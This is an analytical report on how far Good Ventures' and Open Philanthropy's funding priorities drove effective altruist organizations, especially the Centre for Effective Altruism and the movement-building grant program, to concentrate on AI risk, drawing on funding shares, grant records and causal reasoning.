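# How far one funder's priorities drove effective altruist organizations toward AI

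## The funder, the organizations and how influence could be recognized

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to use evidence and argument to work out how a given amount of money or working time can do the most good, and then act on the answer. The name dates from 2011, when a group around the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord chose it for a new umbrella charity. Much of its effort has gone to disease and poverty in poor countries, animals on factory farms, and global catastrophic risks (threats that could endanger billions of people), chiefly advanced AI and engineered pandemics. The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026), a news agency story about AI wealth, gives AI safety and global health as typical causes.

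Since 2022, several organizations that used to serve all of these causes have put most of their new effort into AI. Over the same period, most of the money for movement building (recruiting, training and connecting people who want to do good effectively) came from one foundation, Good Ventures, which had funded work on AI risk since 2015. The organizations may have followed their funder, or they may have reached the same conclusion about AI on their own. These explanations can both be partly true of the same organization, and they are hard to tell apart for an outsider who sees only the result.

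### Good Ventures and its adviser

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, a former newspaper reporter, set up Good Ventures in 2011 to give away the vast majority of their wealth. In *Our Story*, they recall that most people told them to follow their passions, which did not get them very far. A conversation with Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, an organization that researches which charities do the most good per dollar, proved more useful. He told them about iodine deficiency, a leading cause of intellectual disability that iodized salt easily prevents, and they wondered how many other problems were like it.

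Good Ventures never hired its own foundation staff to work out where to give, and searched together with GiveWell instead. *GiveWell and Good Ventures* (Karnofsky, 2012) described the two organizations as working as one team while each kept full authority over its own money. Their joint project began as GiveWell Labs, was renamed Open Philanthropy in 2014 and, according to GiveWell (2017), became independent in June 2017. On November 18, 2025, it renamed itself Coefficient Giving. It explained the change as part of an effort to serve many donors, and turned its program areas into funds that others can join (Coefficient Giving, 2025). This report uses the name Open Philanthropy for events before that date and Coefficient Giving for events after it.

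Good Ventures still provides most of Open Philanthropy's funding. In its review of 2024, Open Philanthropy said that about 15 percent of its funding came from other donors. For 2025, Berger (2026) reported in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that over $200 million came from other donors, out of a total of more than $1 billion.

Open Philanthropy divided its grantmaking into two parts. Global health and wellbeing covered malaria prevention, vaccine research, lead poisoning, farm animals, economic growth, and a program for effective giving and careers. Global catastrophic risks covered AI, biosecurity, forecasting, and the Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building program (the capacity-building program), which pays organizations to find and support people who want to work on these risks.

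The funder as a whole still gives much of its money to causes other than AI. TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) puts its giving since 2014 at about $7 billion and its expected giving for 2026 at $2 billion, roughly half of that for global health charities that GiveWell recommends. At the end of November 2026, the new commitment described in Reid's *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (2026) brought the total for those recommendations to $4.5 billion over three years. A grantee's exposure to the funder's interest in AI therefore depends a great deal on which part of the funder pays it. Malaria grants, for example, don't push a charity toward AI. The movement-building organizations got most of their money from the funder's catastrophic-risk half.

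### Who decides

Coefficient Giving recommends grants, and outside payers such as the Good Ventures Foundation fund them. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes the current steps. A staff member, who has usually found the grantee directly, spends one to three months on a typical investigation and writes up the case for senior colleagues. If they approve it, the recommendation goes to the outside payer for legal checks and a formal decision. More than 99.5 percent of the grants senior colleagues approved have been paid, and in most of the exceptions the grantee had asked to cancel or postpone.

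That figure understates Good Ventures' influence over which grants are made. Staff have little reason to write up a grant they know the donors won't fund, so the figure leaves out refusals of that kind. In June 2024 Good Ventures withdrew from a handful of sub-causes and wrote that it, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision. Good Ventures can therefore rule out a whole category of work before anyone proposes a grant in it.

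The two donors also sit on the board that governs their adviser's grantmaking staff. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists Tuna as chair, with Moskovitz, chief executive Alexander Berger and GiveWell's Elie Hassenfeld as the other members. Staff have persuaded the donors as well. In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview, Tuna says that her heart was in global health for most of her time in philanthropy, and that she came to feel the urgency of AI by watching the evidence of progress accumulate and trusting the colleagues closest to it. Berger was also skeptical of the AI focus when he joined, according to TNW. "The funder's priorities" is therefore shorthand for positions that a few dozen people argued over for a decade, with the donors making the final decisions.

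### The organizations

An AI pivot is a decision by an organization that covered several causes to put most of its new effort into AI. The word "new" matters, because an organization can keep its old articles on malaria online, and even keep a few people working on them, while every new hire and project concerns AI. Four organizations supply most of the evidence:

- The Centre for Effective Altruism runs conferences, an online forum and support for local groups.
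- 80,000 Hours gives free career advice, and in 2025 it chose to concentrate on advanced AI.
- Rethink Priorities is a research organization whose subjects include animal welfare and AI.
- EA Funds collects donations and passes them on as smaller grants, a practice called regranting.

The remaining cases are two of the funder's own decisions: placing movement-building money under the catastrophic-risk program, and the 2024 withdrawal, which affected several grantees at once.

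### Five ways to end up agreeing

A hypothetical charity called Weekend School teaches students about poverty, farm animals, pandemics and AI. Its largest funder cares a lot about AI. Five years later, the school teaches almost nothing but AI. At least five histories could explain this change.

A funder could influence an organization by direct request. For example, a grant officer might tell the school's director that the next grant will cover only the AI course, and the director then drops the rest. Real requests are probably softer. Coefficient Giving says its internal discussions occasionally lead to substantial revisions of a proposal, such as narrowing its focus, which the investigator then takes back to the grantee.

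Selection can shift a field toward AI without anyone changing their mind. Suppose there are ten weekend schools with $100,000 each, and five of the directors have always thought AI the most important subject. If the funder doubles the budgets of those five and halves the others, AI-minded schools control $1 million out of $1.25 million, or 80 percent of the money, up from half. This explains a change in a field rather than a pivot by one organization, but selection can also happen within an organization. If the funder renews a school's AI course and lets its poverty course lapse, the school hires AI teachers, and a few years later those teachers help decide its strategy.

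A grantee can anticipate what the funder wants without ever discussing it with them. The director still believes in the old mix of causes, but her grant runs out in spring and she has read what the funder's staff write about AI, so she puts the AI course on page one of the renewal application. Coefficient Giving investigates the case for funding afresh at each renewal, which regularly gives grantees occasion to make this kind of guess.

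Influence can also spread through shared staff and deference. The director's former deputy now works for the funder, and they still have lunch. The director thinks people who study AI all day probably understand it better than she does, and she adopts their view. She might have done so even without the funder's money, which distinguishes this route from anticipation, although the two can look similar from outside. Donors can defer too. Tuna has described trusting the colleagues who were closest to AI progress.

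The last possibility is a common cause that moves the funder and the organization independently. For example, a new AI model might pass the school's final exam and separately alarm the director and the funder's staff. Something like this happened to the funder. Open Philanthropy conceded in its review of 2024 that it had expanded its support for technical AI safety research too slowly, partly because it had been slow to recognize how AI progress was changing the value of that research. This makes it unlikely that the funder was the only source of everyone else's concern.

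These histories differ in what would have happened if the same money had come from a donor with no view on causes. In the histories involving a direct request, selection or anticipation, Weekend School would probably still teach its old mixture. In the deference history, it would have turned to AI anyway, as long as the same people kept meeting informally, and in the common-cause history it would have done so regardless. Most real cases are probably blends, so the useful question is how much of the shift toward AI would still have happened with the other donor.

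### Five tests

Nobody can rerun history with a different donor, but five questions, asked of every case in the same way, get some distance.

1. *How dependent was the organization?* The share of income from the largest funder (funder concentration) is the obvious measure, but it matters whose costs the money covers. GiveWell caps what Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures may contribute at 20 percent of its operating expenses. Billions of their dollars flow through its recommendations all the same, yet most of its payroll does not hang on their approval. An organization that needs one funder to pay its salaries is in a weaker position.
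2. *What did it believe before the money came?* If its leaders ranked AI first in print before the first large grant, a request from the funder cannot be where the belief began. Selection remains quite possible.
3. *What reasons did it give?* Reasons count for more when they are specific and datable, and for most when they are awkward. A leader who volunteers that funding played a part has little to gain by inventing it. A general appeal to the importance of AI would appear in the announcement whatever the real history.
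4. *Does the timing fit?* A pivot that came before the funder's own shift counts against the funder as its cause, and one that came shortly before a renewal raises suspicion of anticipation.
5. *What did comparable organizations with other funders do?* If they turned to AI at the same time, the funder's money was probably not necessary for the turn.

The routes predict different answers to some of these questions, as the table sets out.

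| Route | Belief before the money | Expected timing | Similar organizations with other funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | Mixed causes | Soon after the funder speaks | Mostly stay as they were |
| Selection | Already favored AI | Budgets move, stated views do not | Hold similar views but grow less |
| Anticipation | Mixed causes | Near renewals, or after public signals from the funder | Mostly stay as they were |
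| Shared staff and deference | Mixed causes | Gradual, behind the funder's own thinking | Turn if they move in the same circles |
| Common cause | Mixed causes | Soon after advances in AI | Turn at about the same time |

The comparison with other funders' grantees is the most informative of the five tests but the hardest to carry out. Few such organizations exist; Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* calls Coefficient Giving currently the biggest player. Those that exist often share friends, conferences and reading with its grantees, so when they also turn to AI, either deference or a common cause could still explain the shift.

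An organization's pivot to AI in 2023 or later fits two explanations. One is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, from which many people date their alarm about AI. This is the most plausible common cause of a shift by both the funder and the organizations. The other is a sharp rise in dependence on Good Ventures after Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that same month. Fortune (2025) notes that Bankman-Fried had backed a number of efforts against AI risk, and his fall left the movement with one very large donor where it had briefly had two.

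### What a funding share and a denial can establish

When one funder supplies most of a field's money, the fact that an organization gets a high share of its money from that funder is weak evidence that it turned to AI because of the funder's priorities. Nearly every organization in the field has a high share, including those that never turned to AI. In an invented example, 95 percent of the organizations that followed the funder have a high share, and so do 90 percent of those that decided for themselves. Someone who thought it 50 percent likely that an organization followed the funder should move only to about 51 percent on learning that its share was high. A low share would be better evidence, because it would lower the probability from 50 percent to 33.

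Causation can also run in the other direction. An organization that turns to AI for its own reasons becomes a better fit for the catastrophic-risk programs and may win larger grants from them. Its share then rises because of the pivot, so a figure from the year after the decision is not evidence that funding caused it.

Denials have a different weakness, which is that even an honest one doesn't rule out selection. Suppose Weekend School's director says that nobody pressured her and that she changed the curriculum because of what she saw AI do. If she is honest, and there is usually no reason to think otherwise, the funder didn't ask for the change and she didn't deliberately tailor the curriculum to please it. It is harder to rule out that she anticipated the funder's wishes without noticing. Her account also doesn't explain why a person with her view runs a school with a large budget while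 a person with another view runs a small one, or none, and she may not know the reason. Better evidence would come from the applicants whom the funder turned down or stopped funding, and from what became of their work.

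## How movement-building money came under the catastrophic-risk program

One team in the catastrophic-risk half of Open Philanthropy made the movement-building grants. It was willing to fund conferences and student groups that also covered malaria or farm animals, but it hoped the grants would produce people who would go on to work on catastrophic risks. This arrangement existed years before the organizations' AI pivots, so it could have helped cause them.

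### The first grants

Before September 2016, Open Philanthropy had given only $10,000 to groups that set out to promote effective altruism, for students at Berkeley. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Holden Karnofsky (2016) explained why he had gone from being a skeptic of such grants to an advocate. He first met the argument that advanced AI could be dangerous in 2007, and guessed that experts had good reasons to ignore it. As he got to know AI researchers, he concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise, and that much of the attention the problem received came from effective altruists. He came to see their concern, which he had considered a "strange preoccupation," as an early insight, and his opinion of them rose.

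He had other reasons too. His staff had investigated farm animal welfare and biosecurity, which were also popular among effective altruists, and judged them favorably. The movement had also supplied GiveWell and Open Philanthropy with donors and good job candidates. But he said that his new views on AI and on the movement reinforced each other, and that together they were a major factor in Open Philanthropy's decision to fund both.

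The movement therefore influenced the funder first, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the funder brought AI into effective altruism from outside. An explanation by selection fits better. Karnofsky was writing about one part of the movement, the people he had not met as supporters of GiveWell's charities. Once they had persuaded him, his organization's money could help that part grow faster than the rest.

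Nick Beckstead, a program officer who was also Karnofsky's housemate, led the new work part-time. Karnofsky thought his changing social circle had been a relatively minor influence on his views. The first sizable grants came in 2016. The Center for Applied Rationality, which taught workshops on reasoning, and Founders Pledge, which asks entrepreneurs to commit part of their proceeds to charity, received $1 million each. SPARC, a summer program for mathematically talented teenagers, received $300,000. None of the three was strictly an AI organization. Movement-building money from all sources grew by about 70 percent in 2017 and doubled in 2018, mainly because Open Philanthropy made follow-up grants to organizations it already supported.

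### Zabel's team

Claire Zabel took over from Beckstead in early 2019, and three colleagues had joined her by the end of 2021. In *Update from Open Philanthropy’s Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* (2022), she described the team's goal as increasing the number of people who were motivated and well placed to work on longtermist projects. Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future, for example by preventing human extinction, should be a leading moral priority. The team's money came from Open Philanthropy's longtermist budget, but its grants mostly paid for recruiting and support rather than direct work on catastrophic risks.

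The team committed about $17 million in 2019, $26 million in 2020 and $60 million in 2021. When Zabel wrote in early 2022, it had already committed more than $65 million that year, and she hoped to double its giving several more times.

By Zabel's account, the team at first spent much of its time asking whether proposals were good enough to fund. By 2022 she thought that most of what it wanted to fund would meet that standard, because funding for longtermist work had grown so much, and that suitable people had become scarcer than money. The team therefore put more effort into creating programs, including undergraduate scholarships, grants for new university courses and support for people early in their careers. This let it decide what kinds of projects people could apply to, as well as choose among other people's ideas.

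A grantee didn't have to share the team's goal. Zabel wrote in a footnote that the team sometimes supported projects with other aims because it thought they were valuable enough for movement building, and that its motives in those cases might differ from those of the people running the projects. This counts against the simplest account of the funder's influence, that a broad organization had to narrow its focus to get a grant.

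This still leaves room for grantees to anticipate what the funder wants. Suppose that the hypothetical Weekend School sends 20 graduates a year into malaria work and two into AI safety, while a rival school sends four into AI safety and none anywhere else. Measured by the team's goal, the rival has done twice as well. The team may fund both schools and never mention malaria to either, but Weekend School's director will probably open her renewal application with the two graduates who went into AI. Real decisions were less mechanical, and Zabel worried about chasing impressive numbers instead of helping a few exceptional people. But her team valued those people for what they might do about longtermist problems.

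Zabel also listed projects on which she could imagine spending tens of millions of dollars more. Recruiting specifically for AI safety came first, followed by books and videos about effective altruism and new technology, training in careful reasoning, and outreach beyond the English-speaking West. She published the list months before ChatGPT came out, so ChatGPT can't have prompted the funder's wish for more AI-specific recruiting, though it might explain how quickly the funder later acted on that wish.

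### Taking over the university groups

Many people first meet effective altruism through student groups, and for years the Centre for Effective Altruism funded most of the groups' paid organizers. In May 2021 the Centre narrowed its support to selected universities, cities and countries, and the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, one of the EA Funds, began making grants to groups elsewhere. Open Philanthropy then took over most of the funding for university groups from the Centre in April 2022 and from the Infrastructure Fund that August.

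Open Philanthropy already provided most of the Centre's money, so the takeover changed who chose the groups more than who paid for them. Previously, staff at the Centre, which had a general mission, made that choice. After the takeover, student organizers applied directly to the funder's team, whose goal was to find people for longtermist work.

The amounts were modest. In 2022, Open Philanthropy spent about $3 million on fellowships for university organizers, compared with an estimated $500,000 to $2 million from the Centre the year before. Groups of every kind, including those in cities and countries, received about $13.5 million that year out of roughly $122 million for movement building. It is also unclear how much difference the money made. One local organizer reported that a grant for a year of paid staff led to a few more events but no appreciable change in growth or attendance. If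 that was typical, volunteers would have kept many groups going without the funder, and its preferences would have had less influence on what students heard.

### A much smaller program for global health

In February 2022, Open Philanthropy announced that it wanted a second movement-building program, for people who cared about global health and wellbeing. It said its existing program "evaluates grants through the lens of longtermism." Open Philanthropy had therefore disclosed how it routed the money well before most of the AI pivots. In July, Robinson (2022) announced in *Incoming Program Officer for Effective Altruism Community Growth (Global Health and Wellbeing)* that James Snowden, who had spent more than five years at GiveWell, would run the new program. His work might include fundraising for effective charities, starting new ones, spreading effective altruism to more countries and helping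 people choose careers in global health.

The Effective Giving & Careers program started with $10 million a year. Basnak and Snowden (2025), in *Updates on Open Philanthropy's Effective Giving & Careers Program*, reported that by March 2025 it had made 37 grants worth $28 million. About $20 million went to organizations that raise donations for effective charities, and only about $3.5 million to helping people with their careers. They explained that global health is shorter of money than of people, since charities that prevent malaria can put far more donations to good use than they receive. The catastrophic-risk program's staff thought their own field was shorter of people than of money, so they spent mainly on people.

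Each choice is sensible by itself, but together they meant that the global health program had little to offer an organization that provided career advice or conferences for every cause. Such an organization was a natural grantee of the catastrophic-risk program, even if its staff cared more about malaria. Basnak and Snowden expected renewals to use about 65 percent of their budget, which left an average of $3.5 million a year for anything new. They had found over $10 million of promising opportunities that they did not expect to be able to fund. They also reported that some effective altruists in global health felt undervalued as the movement gave more attention to catastrophic risks.

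Coefficient Giving reported in 2026 that the program had made over 60 grants, worth more than $30 million in total, and had nearly three times as much to spend that year as in earlier years. The program has invited applications from organizations that help people into effective careers, and has begun funding programs for policy students and young researchers. If this money had been available in 2022, a broad movement-building organization would have had a better alternative to the catastrophic-risk program.

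### How much of the money it was

In *Updates to the flow of funding in EA movement building post*, Vaidehi Agarwalla (2023) traced $290 million of movement-building grants and donations made between 2012 and June 2023. She combined funders' published grants with records that private donors sent her, and sorted the entries by hand. Zabel's team directed about 55 percent of the total, or $159 million, including about $12 million that it gave to the Infrastructure Fund to pass on.

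She had to use judgment when sorting the grants. For instance, she counted the cost of a shared office but not funding for the AI safety labs that worked in it. She counted only part of the funding for charity evaluators and research institutes, because movement building was only part of their work.

Agarwalla's result also depended on who answered her emails. In June 2023 she published a total of $245 million and put the team's share at about 65 percent. One donor then checked his records and found that he had given more than three times what she had listed for all "other donors" combined. By mid-July the other donors' share had risen from 1.5 to 9.6 percent, and the team's had fallen by ten percentage points. She wrote that she should have given ranges from the beginning, because people find it hard to let go of a precise number.

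She put the true total at $300 million to $350 million. If it was $350 million and all the missing money came from other funders, Open Philanthropy's overall share would drop from 63 percent to 52 percent. But Agarwalla may also have undercounted the team's spending. The commitments that Zabel reported for 2019 to early 2022 add up to about $168 million, which is more than Agarwalla traced to the team up to June 2023. The figures don't contradict each other, because a commitment can cover several years and some of the team's grants may not count as movement building, but they make it hard to argue that Agarwalla overstated the team's spending.

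The *EA Meta Funding Landscape Report*, published in April 2024 by the Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH), gave a second estimate. A group of donors had commissioned it to learn what was short of money. "Meta" work does good indirectly, by comparing causes, raising donations or developing talent. CEARCH counted $109 million in funding for such work in 2021, $193 million in 2022 and $117 million in 2023, and attributed $299 million of the three-year total, about 71 percent, to Open Philanthropy. The next two largest funders, GiveWell and EA Funds, also received money from Open Philanthropy. CEARCH excluded FTX's grants because the bankrupt company's efforts to recover them had made them more like loans.

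| Estimate | Period | FTX included | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwalla: Zabel's team, including money passed through the Infrastructure Fund | 2012 to June 2023 | Yes | 55% |
| Agarwalla: all of Open Philanthropy, including the same money | 2012 to June 2023 | Yes | 63% |
| The same data with FTX removed | 2012 to June 2023 | No | 74% |
| CEARCH: all of Open Philanthropy | 2021 to 2023 | No | 71% |

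Most of the apparent disagreement between Agarwalla's and CEARCH's estimates comes from their different numerators and denominators. FTX supplied almost 15 percent of the money in Agarwalla's data, and without that money, her figure for all of Open Philanthropy is within a few percentage points of CEARCH's. The different starting years hardly matter, because the traceable total for 2012 to 2016 was only about $9 million. CEARCH's definition is broader in one respect, since it includes grantmakers' spending on their own research into priorities.

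The yearly totals also rose and fell with this one program. According to CEARCH, the program's grants tripled between 2021 and 2022, then fell in 2023 to twice their 2021 level. A few organizations had budgets above $1 million a year without Open Philanthropy's money, among them Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors. Most others of that size had no other funder to turn to if this team lost interest.

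### From effective altruism to AI

The team was originally called Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism). Agarwalla still used that name in the summer of 2023, but by April 2024 CEARCH was calling it Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building. Effective altruist organizations remained among its grantees after the name changed. According to Open Philanthropy's program page, *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building*, the program aimed in July 2025 to "increase the number of people who aim to prevent catastrophic events" and to help them reach their goals, with a special focus on AI and biosecurity. It mainly funded work to find and support people who were, or might become, "helpful partners, critics, and grantees." By then it had made over 1,310 grants worth more than $500 million.

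The funder also applied the new label to old grants. Its database lists a 2020 grant of $4.1 million, for the Centre for Effective Altruism's general costs and community building, under Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building, a name that did not exist at the time. The label identifies the budget that paid for a grant, but it is poor evidence of what the grantee promised to do with the money.

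In August 2024 the team replaced its 2021 open call for outreach projects with two new ones. Rose and Bergal (2024), in *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, invited proposals to bring new people into work on AI risk, support those already there, or improve public discussion of it. They defined transformative AI as AI that changes civilization at least as much as the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution did. The other call covered effective altruism, catastrophic risks in general, biosecurity, forecasting and further topics. Open Philanthropy told applicants that their choice of call was unlikely to affect the outcome, so the split did not separate money for AI from the rest.

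The AI call was open to nearly anything that builds capacity, including courses, local groups, podcasts, career advice and office space, while the call for other topics was for programs and events. Someone who wanted to start a podcast about AI risk could apply through the AI call, but someone who wanted to start one about effective altruism as a whole had to use the team's general application form. A director could reasonably have taken this as a hint about what the funder wanted to see next. The second call was still open in March 2026, when CSDE, a research center at the University of Washington, advertised it in *Funding for Programs and Events on Global Catastrophic Risk, Effective Altruism* (2026).

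In 2025, Coefficient Giving's *Senior Generalist Roles on our Global Catastrophic Risks Team* listed capacity building as a team alongside Navigating Transformative AI, the funder's main AI program. In 2026, its *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists* placed capacity building inside that program, together with technical safety research, AI policy and a new group under Zabel for projects that matter most if transformative AI arrives soon. The whole catastrophic-risk division expected to grant about $1 billion in 2026, up from an expected $500 million or more in 2025.

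Asya Bergal wrote in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) that the team is now "mostly focused on AI." It gave away over $150 million in 2025, about 15 times the usual annual budget of its global health counterpart. The team's 11 staff make up a third of Coefficient Giving's grantmaking capacity for AI.

Coefficient Giving still provides general support for effective altruism through a separate fund, *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*, led by Eli Rose, who also directs capacity building. The fund pays for work on catastrophic risks that the dedicated AI and biosecurity funds don't cover, including projects to strengthen the effective altruism movement. It groups the movement with other networks that direct people and money toward reducing these risks. In April 2026 its page listed a total of more than 250 grants and $400 million. This total is lower than the older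 program's because it covers a different set of grants, so it doesn't show that the funder has cut back.

Forecasting followed a similar path. Open Philanthropy launched a program in 2024 to support forecasting platforms, tournaments and research on making predictions more accurate. The program granted about $16 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving closed the Forecasting Fund on March 30, 2026, and said it would continue to make key forecasting grants through Navigating Transformative AI and other funds. Forecasting is useful for many causes, as effective altruism is meant to be, but a project about, say, malaria or national elections will probably now find it harder to get money from the funder than one about AI, which still has an obvious source of money there.

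### The funder's reasons

Zabel mainly argued that longtermist projects had more money than suitable people. If so, a dollar spent bringing in a good researcher does more than a dollar added to an existing lab's budget. Bergal similarly argues that persuading an equally talented friend to make a career of AI safety is likely to be worth much more than spending the same small amount of time working on it directly. When Bergal divided her time between technical AI safety grants and capacity building, she came to think that the capacity-building team had several times the impact, perhaps ten times.

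The argument depends on outsiders being able to change people's careers in a predictable way. To test this, the team surveyed people who were working on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, in 2020 and again in 2023. In the second survey, the team asked 329 respondents to name the four largest influences on their careers, without prompting them about particular programs. Sixty percent named at least one program or organization that the team was funding. A quarter named a university group, a fifth named 80,000 Hours, and 12 percent named the Centre for Effective Altruism's conferences.

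Bergal acknowledges that the team found respondents ad hoc, partly through the organizations it was evaluating, that people answering a funder's survey may be inclined to think of what it funds, and that the answers mostly reflect the years 2020 to 2022. Everyone in the sample was also already working on these risks or likely to do so, so the survey can't show how many people went through the same programs and did something else. Even with generous allowance for these weaknesses, 60 percent is high, and it is good evidence that broad effective altruist organizations did bring people into AI safety.

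The survey provides no evidence about their value for other causes, and disagreement over that omission is more about values and priorities than data. A university group that sent ten students into global health would have earned no credit. People who think preventing catastrophe matters far more than anything else will see little wrong with that, while people who give real weight to several causes will want a funder that counts all ten students. Open Philanthropy did set up a second program for part of this purpose, but CEARCH noted "massive differences in willingness-to-pay" for movement building between Open Philanthropy's two halves, and predicted that more money would be available on the longtermist side as a result. CEARCH also found that EA Funds and the Meta Charity Funders, which had commissioned its work, favored funding movement building across causes, though on a much smaller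 scale.

The funder's reason for supporting broad organizations may also be getting weaker. Bergal thinks that before 2023 many more of the people doing valuable AI safety work came to it through effective altruism, and that newcomers now more often encounter AI safety directly. In 2020, a general conference was a good place to look for future AI researchers, even for a funder with no interest in the sessions on animal welfare. By 2026, a funder may find more of them by spending the same money on an AI safety course. A broad organization could therefore come under pressure to specialize even though its funder still wants the same thing from it.

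## The Centre for Effective Altruism: a general mission with a specialized funder

The Centre for Effective Altruism promotes a way of thinking about how to do good, and officially it doesn't favor any one cause. In 2023, about 80 percent of its money came from the capacity-building program, which does favor some causes. Even so, the Centre has not pivoted to AI. Its funder's priorities seem to have had a narrower effect on which of the Centre's many possible projects went ahead.

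The Centre runs EA Global, conferences for people who already know the movement's ideas well, and supports EAGx, smaller conferences run by local organizers. It advises and funds student and city groups, teaches introductory courses online, and runs the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. It also handles complaints about misconduct and speaks to the press about the movement. Its 2023 budget of $31.4 million included $15.4 million for events and $6.9 million for groups.

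### Where the 80 percent comes from

In November 2023, Ben West, then the Centre's interim head, appealed for donations on the EA Forum. He explained in a footnote that the capacity-building program tries to pay no more than its "fair share" of organizations like the Centre, and that its share that year was 80 percent. A shorter appeal on the Centre's website, *CEA is fundraising, and funding constrained* (2023), told donors to expect similar support from the program in 2024 but did not give the percentage.

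West didn't say whether he meant 80 percent of the budget or of actual spending, which came to only $25.1 million. The grant records fit spending better. Open Philanthropy's list of grants to the Centre includes about $16.7 million awarded in 2023 for general costs and the groups team. A separate page, Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism — General Support (EVF USA)*, lists another $3.5 million that appears to date from the same year. The total, $20.2 million, is about 80 percent of $25.1 million. The match is probably partly coincidence, since a grant made in one year often pays for work in the next, but the records give no reason to think West overstated the share.

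The most recent precise figure for the Centre is the one for 2023. In August 2024, its new chief executive, Zach Robinson, wrote that the majority of its funding came from the capacity-building program. The charity that hosts the Centre reported the same dependence in Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2025), which covers the year to June 2025. But those accounts also include other projects, such as 80,000 Hours until it left in March 2025, so the Centre's own share could have been higher or lower.

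The trustees named the loss of Open Philanthropy's funding among the charity's main risks. If Open Philanthropy stopped funding a project, they expected it to give "ample warning" so that they could scale the work down. This plan assumes that no other funder would step in.

Nearly all of Open Philanthropy's money for the Centre came through the funder's catastrophic-risk half. Open Philanthropy lists 22 grants from 2017 to 2024, totaling about $108 million. Grants labeled as coming from the capacity-building program make up 92 percent of that total, and the AI and biosecurity programs account for most of the rest. None is labeled as coming from the global health program. Some of the money paid for things other than the Centre's own programs, such as shared offices, but the imbalance is too large for that to matter much.

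The Centre briefly had a second large donor. By August 2022 it had received nearly $14 million from FTX's Future Fund, compared with $34.7 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for Effective Altruism*. Its spending rose from $6.9 million in 2021 to roughly $30 million in 2022. FTX then collapsed, and for 2024 West expected only about $2 million from established donors other than the capacity-building program, less than a third of what the Centre spent in 2021.

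### Talent and willingness to pay

One reader of West's appeal asked why the Centre didn't get more funding from the global health side of Open Philanthropy. The reader would have much preferred that the Centre get 50 percent of its income from the catastrophic-risk side and 35 percent from global health. West replied that the Centre had asked, and that the global health program had recently paid for a summit on effective giving. He did not want to speak for the funder, but his understanding was that the capacity-building program had "a higher willingness to pay for talent."

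West said that, as far as he knew, Open Philanthropy had never asked the Centre to stop an activity because it wasn't focused enough on catastrophic risks. But it had declined to fund some activities for that reason, and in practice the Centre would not do them unless it found money elsewhere.

This is selection within one organization, because only projects that interested the program got staff and a budget. West had some incentive to mention it, since he was writing partly for donors who might want a Centre less focused on catastrophic risks. But he told those donors that he hesitated to press the point because he found it hard to predict what Open Philanthropy would fund next. I would expect someone who was exaggerating to have been less careful.

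### The critics' argument

One critic on the EA Forum compared CEA to an imagined Center for Medical Studies that gets about 80 percent of its money from a group interested only in cardiology. The center responds to its incentives by hiring many cardiologists, nudging medical students toward cardiology, and devoting one of its flagship conferences to the subject. The critic objected to the center doing this under a name that promises a balanced view of medicine, and to its letting outsiders think it speaks for the whole profession, but not to the activities themselves.

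The comparison works well as a complaint about labeling but less well as evidence of bias, because effective altruism is supposed to rank problems and medicine mostly isn't. If the imaginary center had set out to discover which diseases deserve the most attention, and had honestly concluded that heart disease comes first, its many cardiologists would be the result of its research. An outsider would need to know whether the center reached that conclusion before or after the cardiologists' money arrived, and the comparison leaves this out.

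A second critic described how the imbalance could sustain itself:

1. The capacity-building program supplies most of the money for the movement's central organizations.
2. Those organizations give more of their attention to catastrophic risks.
3. The movement shifts the same way, because members defer to the organizations or because people with other priorities drift off.
4. Funders who care about poverty or animals look at what the organizations now do and decide, perhaps correctly, that paying for it wouldn't help their causes much.
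5. The organizations depend even more on the capacity-building program, and the cycle starts again.

This loop can happen without anyone acting badly or making a mistake. The global health funder in step 4 is accurately judging the Centre as it is at that point.

The Centre is influential enough for step 3 to be possible. West reports that when 80,000 Hours surveyed its users in 2022, 64 percent cited the EA Forum as an influence on their career plans and 44 percent cited EA Global. A reader of Robinson's *CEA will continue to take a principles-first approach to EA* (2024) suggested another path, in which the work the Centre can get funded affects who wants a job there, and the people it hires then decide which experts to trust. Their opinions would only appear independent of the funder.

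Robinson himself had worried about a similar feedback loop. The Centre sometimes defers to surveys of people at the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting of the movement's leaders. If respondents favor work on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster), the Centre may invite more people who do that work, and they will answer the next survey.

The Centre's grantmaking shows how such a preference could reach local groups. From 2018 to 2021, it judged its grants to these groups mainly by looking for members who had gone on to potentially high-impact jobs. The person who ran those grants later called this a mistake. The measure gave organizers a reason to steer students toward jobs the Centre would recognize, whether or not those jobs suited the students. There is no sign that Open Philanthropy asked for this measure, although it resembles the one its own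 team used. The reader who commented on Robinson's post wanted funders to stop evaluating general community builders by the causes their members end up choosing.

### Was the global health team simply right?

Perhaps community building is less cost-effective in global health, where money is scarcer than people. If so, the two halves of Open Philanthropy had good reason to pay different amounts for it, and the loop isn't needed to explain the difference.

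One test of this is the global health program's funding of organizations other than the Centre. If the Centre's interest in catastrophic risks had deterred the program, the program should have spent freely on recruitment and career advice elsewhere. But careers received only about an eighth of the money that Basnak and Snowden reported. This suggests a general reluctance to pay for talent, which fits the cost-effectiveness reply better than the loop.

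The order of events supports the same conclusion. Open Philanthropy's grants to the Centre began in 2017 and its global health program for movement building began in 2022, so for five years there were no staff in such a program for the Centre to alienate. The loop can't explain how the imbalance started, though it could help explain why it lasted.

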